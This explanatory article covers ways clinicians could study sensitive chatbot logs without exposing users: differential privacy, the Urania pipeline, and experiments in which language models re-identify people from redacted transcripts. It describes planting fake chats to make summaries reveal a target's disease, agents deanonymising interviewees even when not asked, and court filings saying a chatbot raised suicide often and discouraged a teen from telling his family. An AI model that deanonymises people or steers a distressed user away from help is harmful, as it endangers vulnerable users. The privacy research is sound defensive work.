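# How outside clinicians could study sensitive chatbot conversations without exposing the users

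## What chatbot logs contain and why outside clinicians want them

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which generate text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, and some write about illness, abuse, delusional beliefs or thoughts of suicide. The companies store almost all of the records of these conversations.

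Clinicians outside the companies want to study the records because they could show how chatbots affect people in distress, but the records could also do serious harm if they became public with a name attached. Researchers and lawmakers have come up with several ways to allow this research while protecting users. Companies could publish only statistics, with random noise added so that no single person's record shows. They could strip out names, generate artificial conversations that resemble real ones, or have a language model summarise the real ones. Approved researchers could work inside a locked computing environment, and users could hand over their own conversations. European Union law lets some researchers apply for data held by very large platforms.

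### What a log holds

A chat log, or transcript, is the stored text of a user's conversations with a chatbot, together with times and account data. In February 2026, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis compared the published policies and interfaces of five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek). *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) lists the data that ordinary use of such a service generates. These include the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, uploaded images and other files, and audio if the user speaks. They also include technical data such as timestamps, account and device identifiers, the internet address and a rough location. Many services also keep a "memory" of facts the user has mentioned or preferences the software has inferred, which shapes later replies. Moderation software adds safety signals, which are flags and risk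 scores attached to a conversation. A log can therefore include a company's automated guess that the user is in danger, which the user may never have seen.

A search history contains much less information than a chat log. It lists short queries and clicked links, so the reader has to guess why someone looked up a drug. In a chat log, the user often explains who the drug is for, what happened last night, or what the doctor said. The log also includes the chatbot's replies, so a clinician can read what it said at critical points.

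A therapist writes therapy notes after the session, chooses what to include, and has a duty of confidentiality. In the United States, legal privilege also restricts the use of these notes in court. Chatbot transcripts lack this protection, as Lubbe and Epstein (2025) point out in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*. A chatbot log is word for word, and it may contain things that no therapist heard. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" on her laptop. Her mother told NPR that Sophie's human therapist had not known she was suicidal (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026).

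### How many users show signs of crisis

The most widely cited estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which gives them as shares of weekly active users and of all messages. Weekly users had grown to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column below applies the October percentages to that figure.

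| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) | about 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.35 million |

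In August 2026, NPR put the number of people expressing suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT at over 1.35 million a week. It combined the October 2025 rate with an updated user count, which assumes that newer users resemble older ones and that changes to the product haven't shifted the rate.

The rates are uncertain. OpenAI called them initial, warned that they might change materially as its methods matured, and noted that one user can be counted in more than one row, so the rows should not be added together. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit indicators, so it leaves out anyone who only hints. A detector for something this rare will also flag many people wrongly. For example, imagine that it catches 90% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. In a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would flag 1,350 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly,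 so roughly one flag in five would be right. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its post gives no error rates for its detector, so an outsider cannot correct the estimate.

Surveys instead measure how many people seek this kind of help from a chatbot. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those were also getting help elsewhere. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 and over. Age explains some of the gap, and "support" is a narrower word than "advice". Under-reporting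 may also matter. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers, told NPR that children were using chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers (quoted in SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026). People may well have told a chatbot things they left out of a survey.

### Who can read the logs today

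All five chatbot providers that Christakis examined reserve the right to have people read conversations, and only Gemini warns users about this in its interface. Reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. Some readers are company staff and others work for outside vendors. Users typically cannot find out which vendors see their conversations or under what safeguards. Christakis worked from public documents and did not audit any company's systems, so his findings describe what the providers allow themselves to do, and how often anyone reads the chats is unknown.

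Police can obtain chatbot logs with a warrant or other legal process, as they do with email, or a company can volunteer them. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* said that a small team reviews conversations in which a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else, and that the company may refer imminent threats to law enforcement. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

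Civil courts are the third route, and the main example is a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers suspected that some users had used ChatGPT to obtain their articles and then deleted the chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that the order "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments" it had made, as Lubbe and Epstein reported that August. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved the following month, but the company had to keep what it had already saved.

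During disclosure, the publishers asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that touched on the publishers' work, arguing that almost all of the rest were irrelevant. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after de-identification, meaning the removal of names and other details that point to a person. She refused to reconsider in December, and Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Judge Wang relied on the de-identification and on a protective order limiting who may see the material and for what purpose. Experiments give little reassurance that removing identifiers protects people who have told a chatbot their life story.

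None of the users in that sample was a party to the case. Lubbe and Epstein worry most about survivors of sexual assault, who may ask a chatbot whether what happened to them counts as assault before they have told anyone. If their own case comes to trial, the other side could present those early questions as signs of doubt or inconsistency. Survivors who foresee this may stop asking. The risk of exposure can therefore harm vulnerable users, the people whose age, illness or crisis makes exposure more harmful than usual, even if no log leaks.

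### What clinicians say they lack

OpenAI consults clinicians through its Global Physician Network, which has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network compared more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from a new model than from an older one. OpenAI chose both the experts and the material. It puts the experts' agreement on whether a response was desirable at 71% to 77%, so a second group of clinicians reading the same conversations might reach a noticeably different figure, but no second group can currently review them.

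The fullest statement of what outsiders want is an August 2026 essay by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the harms of consumer technology. The center has a stake in the matter because it advised the lawyers of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Drawing on conversations with researchers, it lists what they need, starting with the actual transcripts, because usage statistics and aggregate summaries leave out how an exchange unfolds. Researchers also want to follow one anonymised user from session to session, know which features, such as memory, were switched on, and connect transcripts with demographics, health scores or measures of loneliness. The center adds an agreed standard for anonymity and tools for removing identifying details.

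The Raine case illustrates the second item. According to the court filings, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024, and it became a confidant over the following months. The filings describe a chatbot that brought up suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. A clinician shown one evening's chat from the first weeks would have seen a student getting help with schoolwork. Lawyers choose the quotations in filings to win the case, which is a reason for clinicians to want whole transcripts, and many of them, including those of people who were in the same mental state and recovered.

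Researchers who have tried to work without company data have found that their evidence is limited. Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, first tested chatbots with invented prompts and found that they responded appropriately to suicidal ideation only 80% of the time. He told Mills Rodrigo that he then concluded simulations were not enough and he needed to see real people's conversations. His team has since analysed nearly 400,000 messages, but they came from 19 people who had reported being harmed. These messages can show how a delusional conversation develops, but not how common such conversations are or what distinguishes the users who come to no harm. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's chatbot disclosure law, wants data from the companies because without it, legislators cannot tell whether the warnings they now require help.

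Some of the people who want these logs have begun to organise. In *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record* (2025), Mitch Prinstein told the US Senate that legislation giving independent researchers access to social media platforms was essential. He was answering Senator Chris Coons, who was drafting something similar for AI companies. Prinstein also backs the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which the psychologist Zak Stein founded. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced the coalition's launch in February under a slightly different name. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 19 and 20 October 2026. According to SmarterArticles, participants agreed on seven areas of urgent research, with mental illness, crisis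 states and deaths at the top of the list, and on a plan that includes shared research infrastructure. The coalition describes part of its work as a bridge between research and advocacy, and several of its backers want tighter regulation, so the companies have some reason to ask who would read the logs. The coalition could collect only modest data itself at its launch, when Fairplay invited adults to submit an anonymous account of their experience, which takes 10 to 15 minutes.

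### Three ways to expose a person

Handing over transcripts can hurt the people in them in three distinct ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

The most familiar risk is re-identification, in which someone works out whose record it is. A transcript without a name may still mention a rare job, a small town and the date of a hospital stay, and a neighbour or someone using a search engine could identify the user from those details.

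Attribute inference means learning something private about a person from a record, whether or not anybody names them. A user might never mention HIV but ask about the side effects of a drug that doctors prescribe for little else. An employer who already knows the transcript is an employee's, because the employee once showed a colleague part of it, learns the diagnosis without having to identify anyone.

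Membership disclosure is the least obvious kind. The outsider learns only that a person's record is in the dataset. For a random sample of all ChatGPT users, that would reveal almost nothing. But a clinical dataset usually consists of people selected for a condition. If every record in it belongs to someone whom software flagged for suicidal planning, an outsider who learns that a person is in the dataset also learns that they were flagged, without reading any of the transcript.

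The more useful chatbot logs are to clinicians, the more they expose users. For example, clinicians may want to know how a chatbot's replies to users who disclose suicidal thoughts change over weeks, and how those users fare afterwards.

To answer it, a researcher must first find the users. At OpenAI's rate, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would contain about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning, too few to study, so the researcher has to search nearly all of the company's records. The researcher then needs the chatbot's full replies, because a slow drift from urging someone to call a helpline towards agreeing with their despair shows in the wording. The researcher also has to follow the same account for weeks, and each extra week of conversation adds details that could identify the user. Chat logs don't record what happened to the user afterwards. Someone who stops writing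 may have recovered, changed to another chatbot or died. Hospital and death records show which, but they are filed under people's names, so somebody has to match the account to the person before anyone can remove the names.

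## What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs when a condition is rare

Clinicians can learn some things without reading transcripts. A company could count the conversations that contain a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, count how often the chatbot replied with a helpline number, and publish the totals. But exact totals can still expose people. Suppose a company reports that 375 conversations in its research data contain a disclosure. One user then deletes her only conversation, and a week later the company reports 374. Anyone who knows that this deletion was the only change to the data can tell that her conversation disclosed suicidal thoughts.

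Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough random noise to whatever the company publishes to provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The guarantee holds no matter what an attacker already knows about the people in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the method in 2006.

### The definition

Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that differ by one record, which only one of them contains. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set A of possible results,

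Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Pr means probability. The inequality must hold in both directions, so including one record cannot make any result much more or much less likely.

Epsilon (ε), also known as the privacy budget, sets the most that the presence of one record can change the probability of any result. The maximum factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. The same factor limits what an outsider can learn. If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee's conversation is in the data, a result published with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 2.7%, and one published with ε = 5 can raise it to as much as 60%.

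Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. A procedure that picks one of 250,000 conversations at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with δ = 1/250,000 and an ε of almost zero, yet it exposes somebody every time. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution. The probability of a noise value x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so values near zero are the most likely, and b sets the spread. Adding or removing one conversation changes the count by at most 1, so the company sets b = 1/ε. Suppose it publishes 377. If the true count is 375, the noise was 2, and if the true count is 374, the noise was 3. Noise of 3 is less likely than noise of 2 by a factor of e^ε, and the probabilities of publishing any other number under the two counts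 also differ by at most that factor. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

Each further question uses part of the budget. If a company answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and get very close to the true count. The epsilons of successive releases add up, a property known as composition. A company that divides a total budget of 1 equally over 20 questions can use 0.05 on each, which raises the noise on each count from 1.4 to 28. Researchers can compute anything from a published result without using more of the budget. Counts for groups that do not overlap use the budget only once, because each record affects only one of them.

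Composition is awkward for exploratory research because a clinical team that tries 20 definitions of "disclosure" before settling on one uses some of the privacy budget on each of the 20. If several teams want the same data, someone has to decide how much of the budget each may use.

### A rare disclosure, counted three ways

Suppose researchers have 250,000 conversations, and 375 of them (0.15%) contain a disclosure of suicidal planning. That rate is OpenAI's figure for weekly users, applied here to conversations. The company sets ε = 1 and has to choose what counts as one record.

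If a record is one conversation, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the published total is within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. This adds almost nothing to researchers' uncertainty, because a count of 375 from a random sample already varies by about 19 from one sample to the next.

But people who confide in a chatbot often come back. If one person may have up to 50 conversations in the data, removing that person could lower the count by 50. Protecting the whole person therefore requires noise 50 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 71.

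Splitting the 375 conversations into 40 subgroups, for example five age bands by eight kinds of chatbot reply, leaves about nine in each. The split uses no extra privacy budget because each conversation belongs to only one subgroup. With conversation-level protection, the noise is 1.4, so a count of nine is readable. With person-level protection, the noise is still 71, and about four in ten of the published subgroup counts would be negative.

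| What the guarantee protects | Standard deviation of the noise | Published total, 95% of the time | Published figure for a subgroup of nine, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1.4 | 372 to 378 | 6 to 12 |
| One person, up to 50 conversations | 71 | 225 to 525 | −141 to 159 |
| One person, counted once | 1.4 | within 3 of the number of people | within 3 of the number of people |

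In the last row, the company counts people who made a disclosure and puts each of them in only one subgroup, so removing a person changes one count by 1 and the noise falls back to 1.4. These counts don't distinguish a user who mentioned suicide once from a user who returned to it 40 times. Researchers can recover some of the difference with a yes-or-no question about each person, such as whether an explicit plan followed within 30 days of the first vague mention. They have to think of that question without having read the conversations, and every variant of it uses more of the privacy budget. Weekly counts also need more noise, because one person can appear in all 12 weekly counts of a three-month study, which raises the noise on each count to 17.

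A company can also compromise by capping how many conversations each person contributes. With a cap of five, the noise is about 7. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cap that is too low distorts the totals, and one that is too high adds needless noise. The Google system it describes estimates a cap from part of the data, aiming for the 83rd percentile of contributions per person. That is sensible for statistics on ordinary use, but in a clinical study the people above the cap are the heaviest users, who may be the ones clinicians worry about most. Capping also requires the company to keep a stable identifier on every record so that it can tell which conversations belong to the same person, as *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out.

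Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, took the counts from three published studies, added Laplace noise 100,000 times and measured how much wider the confidence intervals became. In a trial of aspirin, 189 of about 11,000 people on placebo and 104 of about 11,000 on aspirin had heart attacks. At ε = 1, the width of the interval for the relative risk grew by only 3%, from 0.264 to 0.273. The 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis was far smaller, and only four of the 55 treated patients died. Its interval widened from 0.46 to 0.67 at ε = 1, and to 141 at ε = 0.5, which is too wide to be useful.

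Shoham and Ligett conclude that the noise does most damage where counts were already too small for firm conclusions. That is true when each person contributes one record, but not when people contribute many conversations. By their formulas, privacy noise exceeds ordinary sampling error when the count falls below roughly the variance of the noise. At ε = 1, that threshold is about 2 with one record per person and about 5,000 with up to 50 records per person. A count of 375 would normally support a decent analysis, but person-level noise with a standard deviation of 71 would ruin it.

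Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. A presentation of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, listed this as a hazard that can create or worsen systemic bias. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy for each subgroup instead of a single overall figure. For chatbot logs, that would mean checking whether the figures for a group such as teenagers with psychosis are still usable, even when the figures for all users look accurate.

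Detection errors may be larger than the noise. A detector with the error rates imagined earlier would report about 1,586 disclosures in these 250,000 conversations instead of 375, a difference far greater than the noise of 1.4.

### Urania: descriptions of conversations with a proof

Companies also want to discover topics they didn't think to count in advance. Anthropic's Clio does this by having language models describe groups of similar conversations, but its privacy safeguards have no mathematical proof. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step pipeline, built at Google Research, that produces similar descriptions under differential privacy.

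1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and another program converts the sentence into a list of numbers, so that conversations on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. It adds noise, so no single conversation can move the centres much. The program then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
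3. The program counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and drops any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold.
4. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster. For each one, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

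Steps 2, 3 and 4 each have their own ε. According to the paper's theorem, the whole pipeline is differentially private, with an ε equal to the sum of the three and the δ of the clustering step. The proof uses the rules above: the epsilons of the three noisy steps add up, keyword counts in different clusters share one ε because they involve different conversations, and the final description adds nothing to the total because it uses only published results. The guarantee therefore holds even if the language models produce bad output. If a user's message caused the model to pick strange keywords, it could change only five keyword counts, by one each, and the noise masks changes of that size.

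If the company draws the fixed list from the conversations, that also uses privacy budget, while a list from public data uses none. Liu and colleagues used an ε of 1 to draw the list from conversations in their main tests.

The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and compared its results with those of a non-private pipeline, a simplified copy of Clio that added no noise. One measure was how many of the non-private pipeline's topics Urania also found. The privacy budget totals below include the part used for the keyword list.

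| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

At ε = 17, the guarantee allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 24 million, so it gives no meaningful worst-case protection. At ε = 5, the guarantee is still weak, and nearly all of the topics are lost. Most of the loss comes from the clustering step, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest.

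Results on other measures looked better but are less convincing. When a language model compared the two sets of summaries, it preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but when the sets were scored separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4. For a conversation in which a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private title was "Russian Language Support and Communication" and the private one was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspected that human readers would notice such losses more than a language model does, and called for human evaluation.

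A clinician looking for a rare subject would probably get worse results than the averages suggest. With 300 clusters, the average cluster holds 0.33% of the conversations, more than twice the share that contains a disclosure in the example above. Conversations with disclosures would most likely end up in a broader cluster, under keywords that describe the majority. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Researchers could instead run Urania only on the 375 flagged conversations, with a keyword list that clinicians wrote beforehand. At about 150 conversations per cluster, the non-private pipeline's target, this would yield two or three descriptions built from those keywords.

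Liu and colleagues made 100 artificial conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, and tested whether an attacker could tell from the summaries if that one was present. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private pipeline. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) presented this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. With only 200 runs, though, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The attack was also weak, doing little better than guessing even against the non-private pipeline.

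Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a much harder test in *CLIOPATRA*. (Peter Kairouz also worked on Urania.) They planted fake chats designed to join the same cluster as a target's medical chat and make the summary name the target's disease. Against a local copy of Clio, every disease the attack named was correct. Against Urania at ε = 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the language model, because noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the summary. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. They used a list of diseases as the keyword list to create a worst case, and warned that budgets this large would be inadequate in practice. The noise therefore protected against the attack, but less so as ε grew, as the theorem predicts. They did not test budgets small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

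### Protecting a person

Urania's theorem guarantees privacy for each conversation rather than each user. Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", but that is accurate only if each user has one conversation in the data. For someone with ten conversations, the bound is up to ten times weaker, so an ε of 5 could become as high as 50. Liu and colleagues list person-level protection as an open problem for their pipeline.

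This gap is common in research on text. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, most papers on private synthetic text do not state what they protect, which suggests that they protect single texts. The guide says researchers can fix this by keeping only one text per user, or by keeping several and adjusting the privacy accounting. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared two ways of doing this accounting when training language models. One scales up the guarantee for a single text to cover all of a user's texts. The other limits the combined influence of each user's texts at every training step.

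The simplest remedy is to include only one conversation per person. Urania could do this now, and its existing theorem would then protect each person, but researchers could not see how a person's conversations changed over time. Urania could also treat a person's entire history as one record and have the language model summarise it. The theorem would still apply, because it does not depend on what a record contains, but months of conversation would have to fit into one sentence. Liu and colleagues tested neither approach.

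Google uses a simpler design in Recorder, its voice-recording app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system. If users agree to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them to sealed hardware, a part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the company running the server. There a small language model sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software adds noise to the category counts, and only the noisy counts leave the hardware. Analysts can change the question given to the model as often as they like, because the guarantee covers the counting, whatever the question. A similar system for chatbots could count how many replies to suicidal users mentioned a helpline, without anyone at the company needing to see the conversations.

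Lagzdin and Ramage give the guarantee as ε = 1 per user. In the technical paper, Cheu and colleagues say that the system protects one upload, so the two statements agree only if each user uploads once in the period. A customer that wants protection per person per week has to schedule uploads accordingly. Google plans to add an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload so that the hardware can group a person's uploads before counting. This would let Google offer person-level protection without showing the identifier to the server's other software.

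Some methods protect units smaller than a conversation. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise to individual characters in emails and clinical notes. A language model can then reconstruct most ordinary words from the context, but it recovers names and similar details about as rarely as it recovers random words. This hides a phone number but leaves the story around it readable. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that Facebook protected single user actions in its dataset of shared links so that it could add less noise.

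A person-level guarantee does not fully protect a secret that several people share. A mother and daughter may both tell a chatbot about the daughter's abuse. Differential privacy limits how much the published result depends on the daughter's account, but her mother's conversations may contain the same facts. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, the user is therefore the right unit of protection only when a secret belongs to one person.

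### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals through one person's record, but not what it reveals about people in general. Suppose a study finds that most users who ask a certain combination of questions go on to describe psychosis. An insurer that sees someone's questions can then apply that finding to them, even if they were never in the data. Differential privacy allows this because the study would have found the same pattern without them. Of the three risks that a transcript poses, differential privacy most directly addresses membership disclosure. It reduces attribute inference only where the inference depends on the person's own record.

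The guarantee also covers only the released results. The company usually still holds the raw conversations, and its employees, its contractors and a court can get access to them. According to the NIST presentation, differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data from hackers either. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) notes that most methods for generating artificial text under differential privacy assume a trusted party that holds the full dataset. Google's sealed hardware removes most of the need for that trust, although Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that it can still leak information indirectly, for example through the timing of computations.

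For clinicians, the largest omission is the text of the conversations. Suppose a procedure always publishes one user's conversation word for word. The probability of that output is 1 if the user's record is in the data and practically zero if it isn't. The inequality in the definition then holds only if δ is almost 1, whatever the value of ε, and a δ that large gives no protection. Adding enough noise to the wording to satisfy a strict person-level guarantee would destroy the details clinicians want to read, such as the point in an evening's conversation when a chatbot stopped urging someone to call a friend.

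## Experiments in identifying people from transcripts with the names removed

A company can instead give clinicians the conversations with identifying details removed, as hospitals have long done when sharing patient notes with researchers. In 2006, AOL published search logs with numbers in place of names, and reporters had to do detective work to trace one woman from them. In 2026, several teams gave language models transcripts with identifying details removed and asked them who the speaker was.

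### How software removes identifiers

The usual tool for removing names is named-entity recognition. A program labels the words that name people, places, organisations and the like, then deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder such as "[name]". Microsoft's free program Presidio works this way. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) describes such masking as standard practice for large public datasets, including collections of chatbot conversations.

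Under the Safe Harbor method of the US health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), a hospital may treat a record as de-identified once it has removed 18 kinds of detail, including names, phone numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every date about the patient more exact than a year. The hospital must also have no knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

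Some teams also remove or obscure details that identify a person only in combination. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional-companion chatbots, draws on tens of thousands of real conversations. It replaces the names of relatives and colleagues with their roles, such as "the user's mother", so a reader can still follow the relationships. It also turns exact ages into age bands and deletes employers, schools and revealing combinations of details, but deliberately keeps slang and emotional tone. A language model can also rewrite a whole transcript, changing the phrasing along with the details.

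Free text is much harder to clean than a spreadsheet, where a program can delete the column for date of birth. Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse, that her son has type 1 diabetes and that her husband moved out in the spring. Masking software finds no name to remove. Suppose also that she lives in a region with a million adults, where one in 100 is a nurse, one in 300 has a child with type 1 diabetes and one in 50 separated from a partner that spring. If these facts are independent of each other, fewer than one adult would match all three by chance, so anyone who matches is probably her, and a month of conversation contains dozens of such facts.

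Wen and Li also found that the identifying information in their transcripts was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time, so Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters.

### The interviews that Anthropic published

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. They had consented to publication, and Anthropic had redacted some details. The next day, the computer scientist Tianshi Li told the company that the redaction could be defeated.

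*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes the test, which covered only the 125 scientists. The interviewer had asked them to talk through a recent research project. One language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. Another, with web search, looked for each publication and rated its own confidence. It was very confident about seven. Li checked those by hand and accepted six, a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. Some of the six had described a dissertation, which has a single author, so finding it identified the interviewee. Finding a paper with several authors only narrows the search to those authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

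The interviews were about work, but some could still embarrass people, because some scientists doubted their own technical skills and others criticised colleagues. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing more. Li points out that the interviewer had told people in the general workforce that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

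Simon Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that extracts identifying details from a text, searches for candidates and weighs the best ones. According to Wen and Li, it identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same dataset. That 27% rate is close to Li's 25%, but both samples are small and, unlike most people, scientists publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

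Wen and Li (the same Tianshi Li) then extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. A first pass gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset and three to a business. For each transcript that led to a person, Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times and kept the match only if the same person came up in at least three runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate was higher among scientists than in the other two groups. In 27 of the 43 cases, the models found the person even when the instructions never mentioned identifying anyone, so training models to refuse such requests would not have been enough.

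Nobody has confirmed the 43 identities with the interviewees, and Anthropic released no list of names to check them against. Some of the matches could be wrong, and a better search could have identified more people.

### Synthetic interviews with known answers

To measure success rates properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects they knew. They chose 822 people who had invited questions about their lives and jobs on a Reddit forum and had linked to a web page about themselves. A language model collected facts from each person's page and wrote an invented interview that hinted at those facts without stating the name. Reviewers then removed the remaining direct identifiers. When 30 human judges tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

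Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Web search helped, but three models that anyone can download and run privately identified 15% to 28% of the people without it, using only what they had learned in training.

Those averages understate the danger because the names the models marked as high confidence were much more likely to be correct. For the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names. An attacker with a thousand transcripts could therefore act on those alone.

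On average across the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's institution, subject and publications together point to one person, while a whole cast shares a film credit.

All 822 people had put information about themselves on the public internet, and Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk to the general population. The 3.4% of real interviews matched under a strict rule comes closer to an estimate for ordinary professionals, but not for patients.

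### Traits and writing style

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether a language model could infer people's age, gender and country from their ChatGPT conversations. They used complete histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported these three traits. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, first removed every message in which it detected users describing themselves outright, such as "As a single mother". It then predicted the traits from each user's remaining messages.

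Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model names the wrong person or fails to identify someone.

| Trait | Language model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model settled on the right gender or country, it usually did so within the first 5% of the user's messages. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It labeled about half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as living elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group.

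The country score is less alarming than it looks, because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese, which masking does not remove. Some place names may also have stayed in the text. The paper's introduction describes software removing named entities, but according to the methods section, the software only flagged them for a separate count. Age, gender and country are much less sensitive than a diagnosis, and Zaman and Garimella did not test whether a model could infer depression or HIV from the remaining text.

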